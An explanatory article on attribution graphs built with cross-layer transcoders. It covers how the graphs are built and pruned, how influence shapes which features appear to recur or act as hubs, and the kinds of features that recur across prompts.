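# Recurring features and hub nodes in attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders

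## What is an attribution graph, and what would count as a recurring feature or a hub in one?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a language model to one output on one prompt. Most of its points, called nodes, are "features", which are units that respond to something recognisable, such as the word "Dallas" or the idea of Texas. Each arrow, called an edge, has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another's activity. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in its present form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technique and mostly uses an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial Anthropic model from October 2024. The core logic comes from an earlier paper,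 *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

Each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in an overview by researchers from five organisations, call such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Finding the general procedure requires tracing many prompts and looking for what the graphs have in common, including whether the same features keep appearing and whether a few features have far more connections than the rest. The answers depend on what one counts, which in turn depends on how the graph is built.

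### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. It first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Anthropic's research model has 18 layers, and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many later studies use, has 26. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the list. This running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and because layers only add to it, later layers can use what earlier layers added.

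A layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention can move information the model computed at "Dallas" to the word "is". The attention pattern is the set of numbers that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one. The MLP works within one position and consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and gives an output that depends on the total.

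After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues the Dallas prompt with "Austin".

### From neurons to features

Neurons make poor nodes for a diagram of a model's computation. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, probably because models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as its input has numbers, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for making attribution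 graphs. Researchers label a feature by judging what it stands for from the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes.

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature reads and writes at one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the type used in both Anthropic papers, each feature reads at one layer but writes to that layer and every later one.

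Reading is the job of the encoder. Let $x^{\ell}$ stand for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ for the activations of the features that read there. Then

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a template for one feature. The more closely the residual stream matches the template, the larger the result. JumpReLU sets any result below a threshold to zero, so most features are off at any given token.

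Writing is the job of the decoder. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum runs over layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers, so features from all of them help reconstruct the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature that reads at layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for each later layer. In a PLT, the sum has only the $\ell' = \ell$ term.

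Training adjusts both sets of matrices together to bring the estimates close to the true MLP outputs while keeping few features active. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest versions averaged 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku.

Models often repeat the same information across layers, apparently to keep it from fading as the residual stream grows. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs a new feature for each repetition, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature that writes to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph's Copenhagen features were all in layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read but may be less accurate, because if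 the original model does build up "Copenhagen" in stages, the graph hides them. Feature and edge counts from the two kinds of graph are also not directly comparable.

### Building the graph

Replacing the MLPs with the CLT often changes the model's output, because the CLT's estimates are imperfect. To study one prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They replace the MLPs with the CLT and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The normalisation factors rescale the residual stream on its way into each component. At every layer and position, the researchers also add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

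With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this doesn't prove that the original computed it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve there but can differ from it elsewhere.

*Circuit Tracing* distinguishes four types of node in the resulting graph:

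- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for the active features.
- Error nodes stand for the differences that the researchers added back. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.
- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

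$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. Take some invented numbers. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and the weight from it to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so the edge is worth 2. If two other edges into "say Austin" are worth 3 and −1, its total input is 4, and it becomes active if 4 clears its threshold. This simple addition works because the transcoder has replaced the MLPs and everything else that could bend the relationship is frozen.

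The weight itself comes from the two features' vectors:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and the target read. The first term is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and the last is the target's template. The matrix $J$ describes how a signal travels from the source's position to the target's, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention, without passing through any other feature. An edge therefore represents only a direct effect. An indirect effect, such as Dallas affecting Austin by way of Texas, appears as a path of several edges. Since the formula sums everything the source writes between the two layers, one edge in a CLT graph can combine contributions at many layers.

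Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one, so the graph has no loops.

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features that played the same role into "supernodes" and drew the result as a small diagram. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. "Capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin" features. A "say X" label marks an output feature, one best described by the token or kind of token it promotes. The model combines this two-step reasoning with a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same mixture in Gemma-2-2B on a reworded version of the prompt.

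The main predictions from the diagram held up in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. The researchers also found "California" features by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

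The graph behind such a diagram is much larger and can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning makes it small enough to read by removing the nodes and edges with the least influence. A node's influence is its share of the effect on the output, summed over all paths through the graph with signs ignored.

An attribution graph can still be large after pruning. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT of about 2.5 million features, and 1,182 features passed their influence threshold. A hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, pins 21 of them in five supernodes. Anyone looking for hubs in that published diagram therefore sees only the features a person selected.

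### Nodes and features

A feature node is one feature at one token position. If a "Texas" feature is active at "Dallas" and again at "is", the graph contains two nodes, each with its own edges and influence, although the dictionary contains only one "Texas" feature. The circuit-tracer library identifies each node by its layer, token position and feature number, so feature 3829 of layer 8 at position 3 is one node, and the same feature at position 5 would be another.

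The difference between features and feature nodes affects every count. With an average of 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt in Haiku would have around 2,350 feature nodes before pruning. The number of distinct features would be lower, because a feature active at several positions counts only once. Papers don't always distinguish the two counts. Birardi and Paulo give 600 to 5,000 as the typical size of a Gemma-2-2B graph, but call this the number of features in one place and the number of nodes in another.

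### Three ways to measure recurrence

A recurring feature is one that appears in the graphs of many different prompts with the same dictionary index. A shared label isn't enough, because although the Dallas and Oakland diagrams have the same layout, a box marked "say a capital" in each could, in principle, hold different features. Indices are comparable only within a single dictionary, so feature 3829 of layer 8 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 3829 of layer 8 in another.

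The most direct measure is the presence rate, the fraction of a set of graphs in which a given feature appears:

$$\text{presence rate}(f) = \frac{\text{number of graphs containing } f}{\text{number of graphs}}$$

A feature counts once per graph, however many positions it occupies. Its rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In a hundred graphs about state capitals, "capital" features will have high rates, but this is not very informative. Ameisen and colleagues suggest studying families of prompts and setting aside the components present in all of them. Their example of a necessary but "boring" component is a "this is a math problem" feature that is active on addition prompts.

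Another measure compares two whole graphs. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are their sets of features, the Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

Jaccard overlap is 0 when the graphs share no features and 1 when their features are identical. If two graphs have 100 features each and share 40, they have 160 distinct features between them, so their overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. The measure weights all features equally, so a marginal feature for a punctuation mark counts as much as the "Texas" feature.

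The share of influence carried by shared features corrects for that. Calculating it means adding up, in each graph, the influence of the features that both graphs contain. The two results can differ, because the same features may matter a great deal on one prompt and little on the other.

Counting the features that two graphs share can easily give a different result from measuring how much influence those features carry. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced CLT graphs back from a score for an internal concept, such as toxicity, instead of from an output token. They describe graphs that differ at the periphery but share a core. Such graphs might have a low Jaccard overlap and still share most of their influence.

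### Three ways to measure a hub

Whether a node is a hub depends on its connections within a graph. The simplest measure of these is degree, the number of edges into a node (in-degree) or out of it (out-degree). Degree means very little in an unpruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that millions of features interact through the same residual stream, so all of them are connected to some extent, including pairs that are never active together. A useful count of edges therefore needs a cutoff, and papers use different ones, which could give the same node different degrees. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops edges below a fixed size, while *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the edges that together account for 95% of the edge effect on the final logit.

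Summed edge weight accounts for strength, so a node with three strong edges can outrank one with thirty weak ones. For outgoing edges, it is $\sum_t |A_{s \to t}|$, with absolute values so that positive and negative edges don't cancel out. However, the sum doesn't adjust for differences in scale between targets. An edge of 2 may be most of one feature's input and a small part of another's, so it helps to express each edge as a fraction of everything entering its target.

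Both of these measures cover only a node's immediate neighbours, whereas influence traces its effect all the way to the output. A "Dallas" feature might have only a weak direct edge to "Austin" but still affect it strongly through "Texas". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) draw this distinction for the Qwen-3 models, using per-layer transcoders. As well as single edges, they measure the proportion of the total flow from input to output that passes through a chosen group of features, along paths of any length.

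These numbers are not enough to call a node a hub without a baseline. A feature can send edges only to later layers and the output nodes, and only at its own token position or later ones. Features in early layers and at early tokens therefore have more possible targets, so a high out-degree may just reflect a node's location. It is fairer to compare nodes at a similar layer and position. Output nodes will tend to look like hubs by in-degree, because every path ends at one.

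Other measures describe a whole graph. Palit and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unequally influence is distributed across nodes. A high value means that a few nodes dominate the graph, but it doesn't identify them or show whether the same features would dominate on another prompt.

Recurring features and hubs differ on that last point, which an invented example can illustrate. The example uses four prompts that all end in "is": the capital prompts with Dallas and with Oakland, one for the opposite of "hot", and one for the season after spring. Each pruned graph has 100 features. A typical feature has five outgoing edges, and the average share of influence, counting only features, is 1%.

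| Invented feature | Graphs containing it | Outgoing edges where present | Share of influence where present | Average share over all four graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "is" | 4 of 4 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| "Say a capital" | 2 of 4 | 30 | 10% | 5% |
| "Texas" | 1 of 4 | 40 | 12% | 3% |

The "is" feature has a presence rate of 100% but is not a hub by any measure. "Texas" is the biggest hub in the table, but only on one prompt. "Say a capital" is a hub on both capital prompts and absent from the other two, so whether it counts as recurring depends on which prompts are chosen.

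The last column can be misleading. Someone who averaged influence over all four graphs would rank "Texas" well above "is" and might report it as important across prompts, even though three of the four graphs do not contain it. Edge counts also depend on whether we count per feature or per node. If the "Texas" feature is active at two positions, its 40 edges may be split between two nodes with 20 each, both fewer than the 30 edges of the single "say a capital" node.

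## How does pruning decide which features and connections remain?

Researchers usually count features and connections in pruned graphs, so the rule for ranking nodes and edges and the cutoffs for keeping them partly determine which features seem to recur and which nodes look like hubs.

### Calculating influence

The algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published starts from the edge weights $A_{s \to t}$. It drops their signs and divides each weight by the total entering the same target:

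$$\bar{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}$$

Each node's inputs now add up to 1, except for embeddings and error nodes, which have no inputs and so have rows of zeros. An entry of 0.4 means the source supplies 40% of the target's total input, whatever the original scale.

The matrix $\bar{A}$ covers single edges. Its square covers all paths of two edges, its cube all paths of three, and so on, with the strength of a path equal to the product of its edges. Adding up the powers gives the matrix of indirect influence:

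$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series is finite because a graph without loops has a longest path. The entry $B_{ts}$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$, summed over every path from $s$ to $t$.

Since most graphs have several output nodes, the algorithm weights each one, $k$, by its token's probability $p_k$:

$$\mathrm{influence}(s) = \sum_{k} p_k \, B_{ks}$$

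If "Austin" has a probability of 0.8 and "Dallas" has 0.1, a feature that affects only "Dallas" gets one eighth of the influence it would get if it contributed the same share to "Austin" instead.

In a graph with one output node, a node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share, and it stops at an embedding or error node. A walk usually passes through several nodes, so the influences add up to more than 1. An 80% threshold means 80% of this total, not 80% of the output.

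### Cutting nodes, then edges

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence, adds up their influence from the top of the list, and keeps the nodes that fall within about the first 80% of the total. It then rescales the remaining edges so that each surviving node's inputs again add up to 1, recalculates influence, and gives each edge a score:

$$\mathrm{score}(s \to t) = \bar{A}_{ts} \times \mathrm{influence}(t)$$

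An output node has no influence on itself in $B$, so the algorithm uses the token's probability instead. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. Other researchers mostly use the same or similar values. Hanna and Ameisen use 80% for nodes and 98% for edges in the Qwen-3 models, while a code example from Hanna and colleagues lowers the edge threshold to 95%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which traces how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts in an external memory, also uses 80% and 95%.

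With the default thresholds, pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, although the exact figures depend on the length of the prompt. Removing nodes probably accounts for most of the lost edges. If edges are spread fairly evenly among the nodes, removing 90% of the nodes also removes about 99% of the edges. Edge pruning then only needs to reduce the remaining 1% to 0.2%.

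Small changes in the node threshold have large effects. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes does not come from errors, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
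| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the number of nodes from 55 to 137. Both cuts use the same ranking, so the 137 nodes include all 55, and the Jaccard overlap is 55/137, or 0.40. Two teams could therefore trace the same prompt in the same model with the same transcoder and publish graphs with an overlap of only 0.40 because they chose different thresholds. A similar overlap between graphs of two different prompts would be hard to interpret unless both graphs had the same threshold.

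### A worked example

The following invented graph has one output node, Y. It also has a generic feature G, which is active on many prompts, a specific feature S, an embedding E and an error node R. After normalisation, the inputs are:

- Y receives 0.4 from G, 0.4 from S and 0.2 from R.
- S receives 0.25 from G, 0.5 from E and 0.25 from R.
- G receives 0.9 from E and 0.1 from R.

G and S each have a direct effect of 0.4 on Y, but G also acts through S. That path has a strength of 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1, so G's influence is 0.5 and S's is 0.4. The same method gives the other two values.

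| Node | Influence | Running share of the total (1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.65 | 34% |
| G | 0.50 | 61% |
| S | 0.40 | 82% |
| R | 0.35 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps nodes as long as the running share is no higher than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, it keeps E and G but drops S, because S would raise the share to 82%. G loses its edge to S and keeps only its edge to Y, which halves its out-degree. At 0.85, the pseudocode keeps S and both of G's edges, even though the model's computation is the same.

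The cut at 0.80 also raises G's apparent importance to Y. With S and R gone, G is Y's only input, and rescaling raises its share from 0.4 to 1. Anyone reading shares from the pruned graph would conclude that G alone determines the output.

Hanna and Ameisen describe a slightly different rule that keeps the smallest set of top nodes that reaches the threshold. E and G reach only 61%, so this rule would keep S at a threshold of 0.80. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two rules normally differ by one node, which would rarely matter.

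The edge threshold can also change G's out-degree. With the node cut at 0.85, S stays, and the weakest of the five remaining edges runs from G to S and carries about 8% of the total edge score. An edge threshold of 98% or 95% keeps this edge, but a threshold of 90% removes it and leaves G with one outgoing edge again.

### Missing features may still be active

S was active in the example regardless of the threshold. A feature can be missing from a pruned graph because it was inactive or because it was active but pruned. A presence rate based on pruned graphs does not distinguish between these cases.

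Mao and colleagues, for instance, prune first and then count how often features recur across prompts. In Qwen-3 8B with per-layer transcoders, they report a cluster of late-layer features in 45 of 60 held-out graphs. If they pruned those graphs in the same way, the 75% rate measures how often the cluster was influential enough to survive pruning. It could also have been active in some or all of the other 15.

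The threshold matters most for features that are always present but never have much influence. On the acronym prompt, the node ranked 100th is in the graph at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.8. If a feature ranked about 100th on each of a hundred similar prompts, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce its presence rate from 100% to zero. A feature with high influence on half of the prompts and none on the rest would stay at 50%.

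Pruning also disadvantages features that are active at several token positions, because the algorithm ranks each position's node separately. If the cut falls at 0.5% of total influence, a feature whose single node has 1% survives, while a feature with ten nodes at 0.2% each is removed, even though its combined share is 2%. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) avoids this in its graphs of image-generating models by merging each feature's positions before pruning. After merging, however, a feature that raises a target's activity at one position and lowers it at another can appear to have almost no effect.

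Influence is also relative to the other inputs a target receives, so a feature's presence rate partly depends on what else is active. For example, a "capital" feature could have the same activation and outgoing edge weights on two prompts but survive pruning on only one, because other features supplied more of the input to its targets on the other prompt.

### Nodes near the output and nodes that suppress it

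The ranking tends to favour features close to the output, because some of the influence stops at error nodes at each step of the backward walk. If errors supplied a quarter of every node's input and embeddings supplied nothing until the end, features one step from the output would share 75% of the influence, those two steps back 56%, and those three steps back 42%. The influence may also be divided among more features further back. Embeddings are an exception, as the worked example shows, because all the influence that doesn't stop at an error node ends at the few tokens in the prompt.

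Output features, such as "say Austin", therefore have an advantage over the features that led to them. This may be reasonable for explaining a single output, but it complicates comparisons between prompts. If output features dominate a set of pruned graphs, their position near the output could be part of the reason.

A feature can also have high influence without helping the model choose between answers. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts where Qwen-3 had to pick "a" or "an" to suit a later word, such as "accountant". The features for the later word carried a small proportion of the total flow. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passed through features that detect the need for an article and promote both forms. Such features could easily recur across prompts and rank highly on each, while contributing little to the choice being studied.

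Because pruning ignores the signs of edges, a feature that suppresses the output ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly. If a feature promotes the output along one path and suppresses it along another, both effects count towards its ranking, even if they cancel out. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero before normalising as an alternative.

The choice between taking absolute values and setting negative edges to zero can reverse a ranking. Suppose G's direct edge to Y in the worked example is negative. With absolute values, nothing changes, so G still outranks S and a cut at 0.80 keeps G and drops S. With negative edges set to zero, S supplies two-thirds of Y's remaining input and has an influence of 0.67, while G acts only through S and its influence falls to 0.17, so the same cut keeps S and drops G.

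Both versions are valid. Suppression is part of the computation, and influence predicts the effect of switching a feature off better than the feature's direct edge to the output does. However, the default method's list of influential features mixes those that supported the answer with those that opposed it.

### Why pruned degree partly measures influence

An edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence. The scores of all the edges into a node therefore add up to that node's influence, so pruning tends to keep more of the edges into influential nodes.

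Suppose two features each have 100 equal inputs, but one has an influence of 0.4 and the other 0.04. Each edge into the more influential feature scores 0.004, and each edge into the other scores 0.0004. If the cutoff is 0.001, the more influential feature ends up with an in-degree of 100 and the other with zero, even though both had the same number of equal inputs before pruning. If a study then found that nodes with high in-degree are also influential, that result would partly follow from the pruning rule.

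Pruning affects output nodes most because the algorithm scores their incoming edges by token probability. A token with probability 0.9 tends to have far more surviving inputs than one with probability 0.02.

A feature's out-degree also depends on its targets. A generic feature with weak edges to many minor features can lose nearly all of those edges, either because pruning removes the minor features or because their low influence reduces the edge scores. A feature with a few strong edges to influential targets keeps them. Pruning can therefore hide a hub with many weak edges. It also changes the counts of motifs, the small wiring patterns that some researchers use to describe a graph's structure.

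### Limits on how much gets traced

Many graphs lose nodes before pruning starts. The number of active features grows with prompt length, and the matrix of possible edges grows with the square of the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen trace back from at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, which is also the default in Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer package. Mao and colleagues keep 4,096.

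Choosing the most influential nodes without the full graph requires some estimation. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a method that starts at the output, traces the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, updates the ranking, and repeats until it reaches a set number of nodes. The method treats nodes it has not yet traced as errors, so it doesn't count a feature's influence through them. This could add to the advantage of features near the output.

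Caps on the number of nodes also make presence rates depend on prompt length. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a limit of 4,096 nodes would cover every active feature on a prompt of up to 17 tokens, but only about a tenth of them on a prompt ten times as long. Qwen-3 with per-layer transcoders will have a different number of active features per token, but the same problem arises whenever a study compares short prompts with long ones.

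Mazur and colleagues tested how limiting the number of backward passes affects the pruned graph. They trace each graph back from one internal feature of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], instead of from an output token. Finding each node's inputs takes one backward pass through the model, and they normally allow 1,000 passes per graph. On 30 target features, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 increased the average size of the pruned graph from 317 nodes to 652. The correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects of removing features rose only from 0.658 to 0.691, but the additional nodes would have greatly changed any count of which features were present.

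### The same threshold keeps different fractions of different graphs

An 80% threshold keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, so the fraction of nodes kept depends on how evenly influence is spread. In a 100-node graph where ten nodes have 8% of the influence each and the other 90 share the remaining 20%, the threshold keeps ten nodes. In a 100-node graph where every node has 1%, it keeps 80.

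FLUX.1[schnell] shows a milder version of this. The model processes image patches and text tokens in two parallel streams, and Mazur and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer and stream. They traced 51 features from the image stream and 35 from the text stream. After merging positions, they pruned each stream separately, using thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, and kept all error nodes.

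| Median size | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before merging positions | 10,356 | 4,092 |
| Nodes after merging | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges after merging | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Pruning kept about 34% of the merged nodes and 6% of the edges for image targets, compared with 49% of the nodes and 15% of the edges for text targets. Mazur and colleagues attribute the difference in nodes to influence being more concentrated in the image stream, where a small group of features accounts for 80% of it. These reductions are much smaller than those in Anthropic's graphs, but limiting the tracing and merging positions had already removed most of the nodes.

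The statistics come from an image model, so they don't show how much concentration varies between prompts in a language model. Where it does vary, presence rates will vary too, because a feature of middling importance is more likely to survive pruning on a prompt where influence is widely spread. Differences in graph size also limit overlap. Two graphs with 310 and 493 features can have a Jaccard overlap of at most 310/493, or 0.63, even if the larger contains every feature in the smaller.

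### Robustness checks

To check how much the result depends on the thresholds, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same graph at many combinations of node and edge thresholds and records how often each edge survives. The tests use public cross-layer transcoders and short factual prompts, 50 in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. With nine combinations, the average Jaccard overlap between two prunings of the same graph was 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama.

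If the node and edge thresholds rise together from one graph to the next, each graph contains the one before it, so the edges common to all of them are just the edges in the smallest graph. Parekh therefore pairs a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold and vice versa, for example 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.9 with 0.95.

A separate analysis of 20 prompts compared graphs pruned at three settings (0.6 and 0.95, the usual 0.8 and 0.98, and 0.9 and 0.99). Only 2.5% of the edges appeared at all three settings, while 73% appeared at just one, which must have been the loosest because the graphs were nested, with each stricter graph contained in the looser ones. The default setting therefore kept about 27% of the edges that a slightly looser setting kept. This comparison shows how much the default removes but gives little evidence about which edges to trust.

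Most of the disagreement is over weak edges. In the test with nine combinations, the edges that survived every time accounted for 81% of the total absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. This is a good reason to prefer summed edge weight to degree.

Even if an edge survives every threshold, that is limited evidence that it matters. Every pruning uses the same influence ranking, so any bias in the ranking towards nodes near the output affects all of them. Parekh found a correlation of only 0.29 between an edge's stability and the approximate effect of removing it. The evidence is stronger for nodes in the stable part of the graph. In a test on 20 prompts, copying their activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes.

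Other checks would address the remaining problems more directly:

- For presence rates, researchers could record whether each feature was inactive, active but pruned, or in the final graph. The model's ordinary run on the prompt already provides the activations. Where tracing covers every active feature, they could also report each feature's influence before pruning, summed over positions, which needs no threshold.
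- For differences in concentration, they could repeat the comparison with a fixed number of top-ranked features per graph. This makes the sizes equal, although the same number of features will then cover more of the influence on some prompts than on others.
- For degree, they could count the edges that supply at least a set share of their target's input, such as 1%, before any pruning. The target's influence would then play no part, and the two features with 100 equal inputs would both have an in-degree of 100. Comparing nodes at similar layers and positions would still be necessary.
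- For signs, they could rerun the ranking with negative edges set to zero and see which features move.
- For caps, they could double the limit on a sample of prompts, including the longest, and check whether the list of recurring features changes.

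## Which kinds of feature turn up in graphs of different prompts?

Most of what researchers know about recurring features comes from reading graphs one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues traced many prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT of 30 million features and listed the components they kept seeing. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are selected successes, which they call a biased sample. The list therefore shows that certain kinds of feature exist, but not how common they are.

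Most entries also describe a role, such as promoting the answer, without saying whether the same transcoder feature filled it in each prompt. Some case studies, including those on addition and on a model with a hidden goal, do track individual features across prompts.

### Input and output features

Paths through Haiku's graphs usually begin with input features, which respond to particular tokens. They continue through more abstract features in the middle layers and end with output features. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the 18-layer model. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", that model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" promote features for putting a D in the right place, which in turn promote a "say DAG" feature.

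An output feature can recur only across prompts where the tokens it promotes are likely to come next. Few prompts make "DAG" a likely next token, so "say DAG" should be rare. Output features that promote a whole category of tokens can appear in more graphs. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" promote "say a sport" features, which raise basketball, football and other sports together. A separate path from Jordan's name picks the sport by raising basketball and lowering football. The "say a sport" features could serve for a question about any athlete. Haiku's graph for a similar question has the same two paths, but the two models have different feature dictionaries, so their features match only in role.

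Late layers of Haiku also contain features that typically activate just before a certain token but lower its logit. One in the Dallas graph lowers the logit of "Austin", alongside the "say Austin" features. Another, from a graph of a rhyming poem, lowers the logit of "rabbit" while raising those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and don't know why the features are so common.

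These features are easy to mislabel. A feature that suppresses "Austin" activates in much the same places as one that promotes it, so the texts that activate each may look alike. Their output weights show the difference. Pruning also doesn't separate them, because the influence ranking ignores signs.

### Features for the domain and the format

Lindsey and colleagues describe a large fraction of the active features and edges on a given prompt as "boring", like the "this is a math problem" feature. On addition prompts, many other features raise the probability of numbers in general, which doesn't explain how the model arrives at a particular sum.

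First-layer features that respond to the "=" token are an extreme example. They sometimes have strong edges straight to the output, where they promote simple numbers, so they could appear in the graph of nearly every prompt that ends in "=", whatever the sum. Edges can also skip layers with per-layer transcoders, but cross-layer transcoders make long edges much more prominent.

Whether a feature is boring depends on the question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some early features responded to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, and others to the start of a document in that language. Someone studying how the model finds an opposite could ignore these features, but they affect which language it answers in. When the researchers replaced one language's set with another's, the answer kept its meaning but changed language.

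Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to find format features in the Qwen-3 models. As the models completed rhyming couplets, "end of line" features were active on the last word of the first line, and "near end of line" features became active shortly before the end of the second. When the researchers multiplied the "near end of line" features by five early in the second line, every model above 0.6 billion parameters produced its rhyme more than two tokens early. Strongly suppressing the same features cut those models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed. Since these features respond to a poem's form rather than its words, they are good candidates for recurring across couplets on any subject.

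Features that track context often stay active over many neighbouring tokens. In Haiku, the nodes for one such feature usually have similar incoming and outgoing edges, so a single feature can add many near-duplicate nodes to a graph.

### Defaults that other features switch off

Some features are active unless something suppresses them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku replied with an apology, saying it could find no record of him. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. These received input from features that respond to nearly any text laid out as a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant", and from "unknown name" features, which a generic "first names" feature helps to activate. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features thus seem to be active by default.

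When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppressed the "can't answer" group, making each feature in it weaker or inactive. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical".

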